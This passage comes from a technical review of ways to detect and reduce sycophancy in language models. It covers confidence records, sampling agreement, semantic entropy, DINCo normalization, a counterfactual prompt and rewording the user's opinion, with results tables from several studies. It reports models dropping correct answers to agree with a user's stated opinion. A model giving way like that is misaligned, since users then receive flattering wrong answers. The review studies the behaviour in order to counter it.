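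But most answers change too early for confidence to decline gradually first. Of the 12,839 changes across all six models, 62% came at the first message and 91% by the second. Answers that changed at the second message have only one confidence reading between the original answer and the change. That reading would be a useful warning if confidence had dropped more than it did for answers that never changed.

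| Model | Score before and after first message, answer changed at second | Score before and after first message, answer never changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.11 → 3.74 | 4.56 → 4.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.50 → 4.53 | 4.55 → 4.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.06 → 3.13 | 3.96 → 3.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.86 → 4.59 | 4.91 → 4.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.99 → 4.20 | 2.85 → 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.39 → 4.14 | 4.63 → 4.72 |

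Falling confidence clearly warned of a changed answer only in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral became less confident by about the same amount whether or not they were about to change their answer, and the other two models became slightly more confident in both cases. Qwen2.5 7B started out less confident in the answers it kept than in those it changed. A warning based on falling confidence would need testing on the specific model, especially because some models' stated confidence falls after any further message, including one that agrees with them.

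### Whether the two studies conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to their first answers, while Huang and colleagues found that asking models for their confidence often makes them abandon those answers. These findings can both be true because the experiments varied different things. Kumaran and colleagues varied whether the model could see its first answer. They never asked it to state a confidence, and it never saw the figure they recorded. Huang and colleagues varied whether a check asked for a score, and they kept the checks out of the model's view. A model could stick to an answer it can see and also abandon its answers more often when asked for a score.

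The studies agree that opposing messages sway models much more than they should, whether the message is a false argument or advice no better than chance.

Neither study tests what happens when the model can see its own earlier confidence figure. A line such as "I am 80% sure it's Canberra" might make the model more likely to keep that answer, or it might draw attention to the remaining 20% and make the model more likely to switch. Zhang and colleagues came closest by adding the likelihood of earlier answers to the conversation, but this preserved accuracy less well than their own method, ConfChat. A direct test would show the model the same answer with and without the confidence figure, then apply the same pressure in both cases.

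### A reference for the operator

An early record of the model's confidence is useful to the operator even if the model never sees it, because a later objection can't change the calibration of the stored figures. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an operator who kept the first answers and their confidence figures would have avoided the rise in ECE that followed the objection. Each figure applies only to the answer it was given for, so if the model switches to Sydney, the operator must not attach the stored 80% to the new answer.

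The operator can also use the record to judge whether a change of answer is justified. If the model chose between two options with a confidence of 0.8, a switch is justified only if the source of the objection is right more than 80% of the time. (BASIL, a framework for measuring sycophancy, uses a similar test of Bayesian consistency.) An operator rarely knows a user's accuracy that precisely, but can often tell that an anonymous "I'm sure that's wrong" is not that reliable.

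A model's first confidence also predicts which answers it is more likely to change. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, when Gemma received no advice, it switched answers steadily less often as its first confidence rose. The operator could send low-confidence answers for checking before the user sees them.

Recording confidence before the user disagrees does not make the model itself more accurate. Unless the operator steps in, the user still receives the answer the model switched to. Leaving the first answer in view makes the model more likely to keep it, whether it is right or wrong. When Gemma could see its answer and got no advice, it kept every answer, including the quarter or so that were wrong, and became more confident in them. Deleting the answer but leaving the objection would be worse, since Gemma switched 85% of the time when it saw the objection but not its answer. The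 safest arrangement these results support is to leave the answer in the conversation, store the confidence figure outside it, and not treat a later figure from the same conversation as an independent check.

### What an early record costs

Recording confidence from token probabilities needs no extra model call, but the operator needs access to those probabilities and labelled questions to calibrate them. Kumaran and colleagues used 40,000 questions, although fitting a single temperature setting should take far fewer. Stated confidence works with any model and takes at most one extra call if the operator asks for it in a separate branch. Asking again after every user message takes up to one extra call each time.

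The largest drawback of an early record is that it can't reflect evidence that arrives later. If the model's first answer is wrong and the user then pastes in a reliable source that corrects it, the stored figure still applies to the old answer, and an operator who trusts it over the new one would undo a good correction. Evidence corrected many wrong answers in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, so an operator who always kept the first answer would lose many corrections. The protocol therefore needs a rule for when to record confidence again. A sensible rule is to do so when a message contains evidence, but not when it contains only an opinion. A person or another model would then have to tell the two apart, which would be hard with the false arguments that Huang and colleagues used.

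The protocol also requires the model to answer before the user gives an opinion. But users often include their opinion in the question, as in "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, is that right?", so there is no chance to record the model's confidence first.

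## Sampling several answers and counting agreement

An early record captures only one of the answers a model might give. An operator can learn more by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers agree.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The operator sends the question to the model *k* times in separate calls, with random sampling switched on.
2. The operator groups the answers that mean the same thing. For multiple-choice questions, this only requires comparing letters. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other as answers to the same question, so they go in one group.
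3. The operator turns the group sizes into a score.

If group $C_i$ contains $|C_i|$ of the *k* answers, its share is $p_i = |C_i|/k$. Self-consistency uses the share of the answer being scored, which is often the largest group:

$$\text{majority share} = \max_i p_i$$

Semantic entropy uses all the groups and measures how spread out the answers are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all $k$ answers agree and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$, when they all differ. The original version also uses the answers' token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well, so an operator needs only the model's text.

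Semantic entropy and self-consistency both work well without user pressure. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True). On school mathematics problems, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.084 for self-consistency and 0.182 for stated confidence.

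### Clean samples and pressured samples

Clean samples come from the question alone, in fresh contexts, while pressured samples come from a conversation that already contains the user's opinion. In a hypothetical example, the operator draws ten clean samples before the user says "I'm sure it's Sydney" and ten pressured samples afterward.

| Invented example | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Majority share | Entropy |
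|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean samples | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% (Canberra) | 1.16 bits |
| Pressured samples | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% (Sydney) | 0.47 bits |

The pressured samples agree more, so both scores make the model look more certain, although the majority answer is now wrong. Only the suggestion changed in the input, so the rise in Sydney's share from 20% to 90% measures the suggestion's effect, apart from random variation. Entropy is the more misleading score here because it doesn't identify the leading answer. Nine votes for Canberra and one for Sydney would also give 0.47 bits.

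An operator can instead score the model's latest answer by how often it appears in the clean samples. Sydney then gets 20%, showing that the model rarely gives this answer without the suggestion. This method ignores any evidence the user has provided, as does scoring the answer's likelihood given the question alone, but sampling doesn't require token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-consistency under pressure by drawing samples after the user objected, and its calibration usually got worse. Tests of semantic entropy with a user's suggestion in the prompt are harder to find. *Not One Belief* does not measure semantic entropy but predicts that it will behave like sequence likelihood, because both depend on the model's next-token probabilities.

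### Separating uncertainty from agreeableness

A model may accept a user's suggestion because it is unsure of its own answer or because it tends to agree with users. Guo, Yan and colleagues use clean samples to separate these causes in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026). Their framework, MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation), has two stages.

In the first stage, the model answers a ten-option multiple-choice question many times, and the researchers compute the entropy of its choices. In the second, the model answers a shorter version with the correct option and three random wrong ones. The researchers then offer another wrong option and ask the model to choose between it and its first answer. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model takes the new option.

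Guo and colleagues call a switch "pure sycophancy" if all the clean samples agreed and "uncertainty-driven conformity" if they didn't. They drew 100 samples per question from six open models and 50 per question from GPT-5.4, which they tested on 300 questions from each of the four tasks, two of which are medical. The table gives the switch rate first for questions where all the samples agreed, then for questions where they didn't.

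| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 37.1% → 50.5% | 32.2% → 43.1% | 13.5% → 40.9% | 22.8% → 33.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9% → 53.2% | 26.2% → 32.0% | 11.8% → 29.1% | 14.1% → 17.4% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2% → 25.4% | 23.2% → 32.5% | 7.4% → 21.4% | 7.4% → 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.9% → 67.2% | 45.0% → 56.4% | 20.0% → 60.6% | 40.4% → 61.3% |
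| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4% → 14.8% | 10.9% → 11.0% | 5.6% → 12.4% | 4.9% → 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% → 48.2% | 24.3% → 54.5% | 7.0% → 77.2% | 10.0% → 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% → 18.1% | 9.8% → 16.3% | 5.5% → 21.9% | 13.9% → 29.9% |
| Average | 29.0% → 39.6% | 24.5% → 35.1% | 10.1% → 37.6% | 16.2% → 29.9% |

Uncertainty raised the switch rate in 27 of the 28 combinations, but by very different amounts. Llama's rate on economics questions rose by 70 points, while Olmo's rate barely changed on two of the tasks.

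The two labels can overlap, because a model can be both unsure and agreeable, so it makes more sense to attribute only the increase to uncertainty. For GPT-5.4 on business questions, that increase is 16 percentage points of the 29.9% rate.

The shortened list of options causes a further problem with the first label. Suppose a model chooses the same wrong option in all 100 clean samples. The shortened list omits that option two times in three, so the model has to choose something else first. In one case in nine, the researchers then offer the missing option as the new suggestion. If the model takes it, the switch counts as pure sycophancy, even though the model is returning to the answer it gave in every clean sample.

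A follow-up test suggests that this matters. When the researchers always suggested the wrong option that the model had chosen most often in its clean samples, switch rates rose even for questions with no uncertainty. When every clean sample is correct, all nine wrong options are tied at zero, so none is more tempting by this measure. Much of the rise therefore probably comes from questions that the model consistently got wrong.

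The main results also use a mild message, "Consider this alternative option", which supplies an answer without saying anyone believes it. Models generally switched more often when the message stated a belief or cited an expert such as the attending physician. Guo and colleagues don't report how switching affected accuracy or calibration. Every suggestion was wrong, so switching could never correct an error.

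### Predicting which answers will change

Disagreement among clean samples can identify some answers that are likely to change under pressure, but it misses many others. Llama switched its answer on 9.9% of all economics questions. This rate and the two in the table imply that its samples disagreed on only about 4% of the questions. A warning triggered by any disagreement would have been right 77% of the time, but it would have caught only about a third of the switches, because the rest happened on questions where all 100 samples had agreed.

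Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in their moral scenarios. They drew 21 clean verdicts per scenario from each model. The effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion, averaged over ten models, was about 40 percentage points larger when at least four verdicts differed from the rest than when all 21 agreed.

But models were unanimous on most scenarios, and these scenarios contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that the opinion moved most. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 17.5 percentage points on unanimous scenarios and by 91.7 points on the ten where its verdicts were most divided.

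Clean samples also help when the model showed the user an answer it rarely gives. Huang and Zhang replaced the model's earlier answer in the conversation with a minority verdict from its own clean samples. When the user objected, models often returned to their majority verdict, almost regardless of what the user said. In the Australian example, if the model first answered Sydney and then changed to Canberra after "Are you sure?", the clean samples would show that Canberra was its usual answer.

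A model that gives the same correct answer in every sample can still abandon it under pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples without misleading context. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Their tests use statements from other AI agents and cited sources, some of them false, which put more pressure on the model than a user's unsupported opinion.

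In addition to counting agreement, Xu and colleagues propose checking how consistently the model gives correct answers to related questions. In a test where other agents made misleading statements, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions that scored highest on this measure, and by 28.8 points on the 35% that scored lowest. The check adds some information, but it takes about 110 samples per question, and the operator must already know the correct answers to the related questions.

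### How many samples to draw

Small samples can make a model look more certain than it is. If a model gives its preferred answer with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* samples agree on it is $p^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of other answers that would still be plausible after perfect agreement:

$$1-p = 1-0.05^{1/k}$$

| Samples (*k*) | Example of use | Plausible share of other answers after perfect agreement |
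|---|---|---|
| 10 | Farquhar and colleagues | up to 26% |
| 21 | Huang and Zhang | up to 13% |
| 30 | Xu and colleagues | up to 10% |
| 50 | Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | up to 6% |
| 100 | Guo and colleagues, open models | up to 3% |

Ten samples are often enough to rank answers by reliability, but too few to establish that a model is certain. Some researchers use fewer for ranking. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.75 for self-consistency with five samples per question about data in tables, against 0.52 for stated confidence.

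Clean sampling takes *k* calls per question, and the operator can reuse the results throughout the conversation. Pressured sampling takes *k* calls after every user message, so ten samples after each of five messages would take 50 calls. Running the calls in parallel limits the delay but not the price.

Grouping free-text answers takes extra computation. Farquhar and colleagues' method compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions. Ten answers need 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

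Sampling can even cost more than using a better model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, consider an operator who samples a small model *k* times and sends a share *r* of questions to a larger one. If an answer from the larger model costs $\gamma$ times as much, this saves money compared with always using the larger model only when

$$k+r\gamma<\gamma,\quad\text{or}\quad \gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}.$$

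With ten samples and 10% of questions sent on, the larger model has to cost more than 11 times as much per answer.

### Errors that every sample repeats

More samples don't help when the model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that four models repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. For errors that varied between samples, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

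Clean samples repeat these errors too, so perfect agreement among them isn't a good enough reason to reject a user's correction.

A different model can catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of disagreement between models to ordinary self-consistency. In tests on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this flagged confident errors that agreement within one model had missed. The operator has to pay for answers from the additional models, but needs only their text. The method DINCo instead combines sampling with asking the same model how confident it is in several competing answers.

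## Asking the model to weigh alternative answers

Sampling shows which answers a model tends to give, but not how plausible it would rate the answers it didn't give. A protocol can ask the model about those directly. The idea comes from research on human judgement. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers two-choice questions and had them write reasons for and against each answer before choosing. This cut their overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, volunteers gave reasons after choosing. Writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, writing one in favour had no effect, and writing one of each did not significantly improve it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied biased judgement rather than overconfidence, and found that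 getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) apply a related idea to language models in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. In their method, DINCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), the model generates several rivals to its own answer, called distractors. It is then asked, in separate calls, how confident it is in its own answer and in each distractor.

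The method addresses a problem called suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the input. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. In a test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3 8B rated ten candidate answers to each question. Its ratings tended to have a higher total on questions it had answered incorrectly.

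Suppose suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence in every rival answer to a question by the same factor, $\beta$. If the answers cover all the possibilities and only one can be right, the underlying figures must add up to 1, so the reported figures add up to $\beta$. Dividing by their total recovers the underlying confidence. With $v(c)$ for the reported confidence in answer $c$, $c_0$ for the model's own answer and $C$ for the rivals, the full formula is

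$$\text{normalized confidence}=\frac{v(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\;v(c_0)+\sum_{c\in C}v(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

If a model gives 0.8 to Canberra, 0.7 to Sydney and 0.5 to Melbourne, and both weights are 1, the total is 2.0 and its confidence in Canberra becomes 0.4. The denominator is never less than 1, so the method cannot raise confidence. Without that minimum, an answer rated 0.1 would end up near 1 if the model rated every rival close to 0.

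The weights deal with rivals that overlap:

$$w_{\text{unique}}(c)=\frac{1}{\sum_{c'\in C}P(c'\text{ implies }c)},\qquad w_{\text{contra}}(c)=\frac{P(c_0\text{ contradicts }c)+P(c\text{ contradicts }c_0)}{2}$$

A small separate model estimates these probabilities. Two rivals that mean the same thing each get a uniqueness weight of one half, so together they count once. A rival compatible with the model's own answer gets a contradiction weight near zero.

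In one example, Qwen3 8B answered that a character in a James Bond film kept a gun in her cello case. It gave this answer a confidence of 1.00, but did the same for a bomb and a stash of drugs. "A jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" each counted about half because they mean nearly the same thing, and "a secret weapon" hardly counted because a gun is one. Dividing by the total of 5.91 reduced the model's confidence in its answer to 0.17. The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the model was nearly right. A low normalized confidence means that the model can't distinguish its answer from the alternatives, but the answer may still be correct.

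Separate calls matter because a model that sees all the candidates together can adjust its figures to add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, asking for ten guesses and their probabilities in one prompt gave an ECE of 0.341, compared with 0.171 for normalized confidence. The weights also matter, since without them normalized confidence had an ECE of 0.358.

DINCo's final score is the average of normalized confidence and self-consistency. In the Australian example, where normalized confidence is 0.4, the final score is (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 if 70% of sampled answers are Canberra. The two measures carry different information. When Qwen3 8B generated ten candidates and then rated them, the candidate it was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

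### Results without user pressure

The table gives ECE and then AUROC for the version of DINCo that uses P(True) as the model's rating. The first five rows use TriviaQA, and the last two use SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

| Model | P(True) | Sequence likelihood | Self-consistency | Normalized P(True) | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.104 / 0.774 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
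| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.243 / 0.764 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.252 / 0.790 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.113 / 0.792 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
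| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.098 / 0.773 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

DINCo had both the lowest ECE and the lowest Brier score for six of the seven models. Normalization also raised the AUROC of P(True) for every model. Dividing every answer's confidence by the same number would have left AUROC unchanged, so the totals used for normalization must contain information about which answers are right.

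DINCo also makes confidence cut-offs easier to set. Almost no pairs of Qwen3 8B's answers had exactly the same confidence with DINCo, while a third did with plain P(True), and no cut-off can separate tied answers.

The advantage shrinks when the operator can't obtain token probabilities and has to prompt the model to list rival answers and state its confidence in each as a percentage. On SimpleQA, this version still had a lower ECE than self-consistency for both commercial models, but its AUROC was only 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini, compared with about 0.75 for self-consistency. An operator without token probabilities who wants to know which answers to check would do better with self-consistency.

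Wang and Stengel-Eskin allowed ten generations for every method that could use them. DINCo used them for five samples and five rival answers, but it also needs a rating for each rival and for the model's own answer. Including the first answer, DINCo makes about 17 calls, or about 13 if the model lists all the rivals in one reply. The ratings are short, so for Qwen3 8B the total computation was only 32% more than for ten samples. Self-consistency with 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCo and was still less well calibrated.

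A version in which the model generates and rates each rival in a single conversation uses less computation, though still 10% more than self-consistency. Its ECE was similar, but its AUROC was lower for all four models tested.

### Adding a user's opinion

Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test DINCo with a user's opinion in the prompt, but they suggest that a model that can't refute a user's claim may accept it for the same reason it accepts an unfamiliar claim in a rating prompt. Kim and Kang's results are consistent with this, since their models gave plausible wrong answers almost as much confidence as correct ones.

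Whether normalization would help depends on which ratings the opinion changes. The table shows three possibilities for the Australian example.

| Invented example | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra, normalized | Sydney, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user opinion | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Every rating rises by a fifth | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Only Sydney's rating rises | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
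| Every rating falls by 60% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Normalization keeps the ratios between the ratings, so it cancels inflation that affects all the answers equally, but not a boost to one answer. If "it's Sydney" raises only Sydney's rating, Sydney overtakes Canberra and stays ahead after normalization. If an empty objection lowers all the ratings until they add up to less than 1, the formula leaves the lowered figures as they are.

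Existing experiments don't settle which case is most likely. In Tran's tests, Qwen2.5 7B gave a low P(True) to the wrong answers it adopted, so a model doesn't necessarily score an answer higher because the user suggested it. But Zhang and colleagues got worse results for P(True) on the same model.

User pressure can also distort the self-consistency half of the score if the operator samples after the user has spoken. If 90% of the samples are Sydney, as in the earlier invented example, and Sydney's normalized confidence is 0.43, its final score would be 0.67. With clean samples, 20% of which were Sydney, the score would be 0.32.

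An operator could avoid both problems by running the procedure in fresh contexts and adding the user's answer to the list of rivals. The model would then rate Sydney without knowing that a user had proposed it. This change would need testing, and the model wouldn't see any evidence the user had offered. It also wouldn't catch a firm misconception, because a model that rates its wrong answer high and every rival low already has ratings that add up to about 1.

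### Measuring how far a user's stance moves the answer

A prompt can also tell the model to consider the opposite of what the user believes. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested such a prompt on six models in *SWAY*. They scored each model by comparing its answers when the user took opposite sides. They used 500 items from each of three datasets: Reddit posts about personal conflicts, where the model judges whether the writer was at fault; pairs of responses, where it picks the better one; and contentious yes-or-no questions such as "Do video games make kids smarter?"

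After each item, the researchers added a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case." They varied how certain the user sounded ("might", "probably" or "certainly") and the form of the sentence, but never added a fact or an argument. The model had to reply with a single token. For the yes-or-no questions, the score is

$$S=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user says yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user says no})+\tau}$$

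where $P$ is the share of questions on which the model answers yes, and $\tau$ is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 60% of the questions when the user favours yes and to 30% when the user favours no, $S$ is $\log_{10}2$, or about 0.30. A score of 0 means that the user's stance has no overall effect, and a negative score means that the model moves away from it.

The score needs no correct answers and no second model as a judge. It therefore measures agreement with the user, and says nothing about accuracy or calibration. These are the averages over all six models and all sentence forms:

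| Task | "Might" or "maybe" | "Probably" | "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Choosing the better response | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Contentious questions | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Models followed "probably" more than "maybe" on all three tasks, but "certainly" had a clearly larger effect than "probably" only when models chose between responses. Part of that increase comes from how the score is calculated. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 after "Consider that it's certainly A," which means it picked A about 93% of the time when the user favoured A and never when the user rejected it. With a $\tau$ of 0.001, the same answers would score about 2.97. Extreme scores therefore show that a model followed the user almost completely, but their exact size means little because it depends on $\tau$.

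Commands beginning "Consider that" generally had strong effects, while sentences phrased as questions had weak ones. On the contentious questions, all three Claude models moved away from the user's view after "Isn't it certainly the case?"

### A prompt that considers the opposite view

Bhalla and Gligorić compared two ways to reduce this influence. The simple one adds an instruction: "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." The counterfactual prompt contains the same instruction, followed by ten worked examples that take the model through five steps:

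1. Note what the user's statement suggests, and give a first answer.
2. Give the answer it would have given if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Decide from general knowledge which side seems more plausible.
4. Give the answer it would give if it ignored the user's assumption.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

The instruction alone was unreliable. It made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more and Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with them more, and it helped least when the user sounded certain. Someone who adds "do not be sycophantic" to a prompt may therefore make the problem worse, and would have to test it on their own model to find out.

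The counterfactual prompt did much better. The table gives scores on the contentious questions when the user sounded certain. The first column averages the published scores for the four sentence forms.

| Model | No mitigation | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
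| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |

(Bhalla and Gligorić give Opus's starting score as 1.40, which is close to its score for commands alone.)

Four models' scores ended up close to zero, while Gemma still followed the user. The user still influenced Haiku, but in the opposite direction. Its score means that it said yes less than half as often when the user was certain of yes as when the user was certain of no. When the user said "probably", the prompt moved Haiku's score from almost zero to −0.24.

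The worked examples may contribute to this overcorrection. In all ten, the answer at step 1 contradicts the user, although the final answer agrees with the user in five. A model that copies the pattern would start by disagreeing with whatever the user said.

The prompt also worked on most models for the other two tasks, even though all its examples came from the contentious questions. The exceptions were again Haiku and Gemma, both on the task of choosing between responses. Haiku overcorrected, and Gemma followed the user more than before when the user said "probably".

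These results resemble what Lord and colleagues found in people, but the two prompts were tested under different conditions. With the instruction alone, the model had to answer in a single token, while the counterfactual prompt gave it ten examples and room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* found that extra room can help even when the prompt doesn't mention the opposite view. A fairer control would give the model equally long examples of ordinary reasoning.

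### Responding to evidence

A model could also score zero by ignoring everything the user says, including evidence. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić had Claude Sonnet write a passage of evidence for each side of 100 of the contentious questions. They then gave Claude Sonnet the counterfactual prompt with one of the passages or neither, followed by the user's opinion.

When the user favoured yes, Sonnet said yes 42–43% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. Its answers moved in the same directions when the user favoured no, and $S$ stayed near zero throughout. So the prompt let the model respond to evidence while largely removing the effect of the user's stance.

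However, the test covers only one model, and Sonnet may already have known the arguments it wrote. All three conditions used the counterfactual prompt, which may have made Sonnet respond less to evidence, as training did in some of Ma and colleagues' tests. Without a condition that omitted the prompt, we can't tell. Because the questions have no agreed answers, we also can't tell whether a shift of about 15 points was the right size.

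The counterfactual prompt needs only one call and no access to token probabilities, but the examples make the input much longer, and the model has to write five short answers instead of one. It doesn't produce a confidence figure. An operator could ask for one after the fifth step, but these experiments don't show whether it would be calibrated. The user's opinion also stays in the input, so the model has to infer how it would have answered without that opinion. An operator who can edit the input could remove or reword the opinion instead.

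## Hiding or rewording the user's opinion

An operator who can edit the model's input can hide a user's opinion to different degrees. Suppose the user writes, "I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?" The operator has four main options.

| Method | What the model receives | What remains of the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore it | The original message, plus "Ignore my opinion" | All of it |
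| Attribute it to someone else | "Someone believes the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?" | The claim, but no longer as the user's |
| Turn it into a neutral question | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | The suggested answer |
| Remove it in a fresh context | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Nothing |

In the first method, the model reads the user's opinion and must answer as if it hadn't, while in the last, the model that answers never receives the opinion. Rewording can work either way, depending on whether the original message stays in the input.

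### How far a bare opinion moves an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, measured the effect of leaving the user's opinion in the prompt. They tested seven open models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option chosen at random. The models had to reply with a single letter.

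On average, the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of this agreement is coincidence, since random guessing would match the user's choice 25% of the time. Three of the seven models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

In other versions, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. This made almost no difference on average, with agreement rates of 62.8%, 60.9% and 62.3%. Wang and colleagues write that expertise changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points, but their results show ranges of 7.2 points for Pythia and 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen agreed slightly more with beginners than with experts. Deleting only the user's credentials would therefore reduce agreement very little.

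The researchers also estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer, the successive processing steps between input and output. The estimates with and without the user's opinion were similar in the first ten layers and diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The model then developed a preference for the correct answer when the opinion was absent, but never a strong one when it was present. This may help explain why a model has difficulty ignoring an opinion when asked to, since it would have to recover an answer it had never strongly favoured.

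Replacing Llama's internal state at layer 32 with its state from the question alone cut agreement by 36%. But layer 32 is the model's last, so this is close to substituting the answer Llama gives without the user's opinion. The method also requires running the question without that opinion, which already gives the operator an unpressured answer.

### Telling the model to ignore the opinion

A set of 60 invented disputes tests whether models can ignore which side is the user's. The researchers wrote an account of each dispute from each party's point of view, using the same facts. In one dispute, a person who cleans up right after cooking argues with a roommate who finds this standard too intense. The prompt always contains both accounts in full, labels one "my side" and the other "their side", and asks which side the model would take. The model has to answer "You" or "Them".

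Each of the 60 disputes appears in four versions, with either party as the user and either account first, for a total of 240 prompts. The content is the same in all four, so a model that judged only the content would favour the same party whichever one was the user.

The researchers measured the bias in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. With $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the scores of parties A and B, the bias toward the user is

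$$b=(\ell_A-\ell_B)_{\text{A is the user}}-(\ell_A-\ell_B)_{\text{B is the user}}.$$

The average was 16.10 for Qwen2.5 7B and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. To turn these into probabilities, take a dispute in which the model has no preference apart from its bias. Half of $b$ then works in the user's favour in each version, so the chance that the model sides with the user is

$$P(\text{user})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b/2}}.$$

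For GPT-4.1, this gives 99%. Merely swapping the labels would move its support for party A from about 1% to about 99%.

The researchers then added one of three instructions: to avoid sycophancy or bias in the user's favour, to ignore that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. The table gives the model's average bias and, in brackets, its chance of siding with the user in an evenly balanced dispute.

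| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
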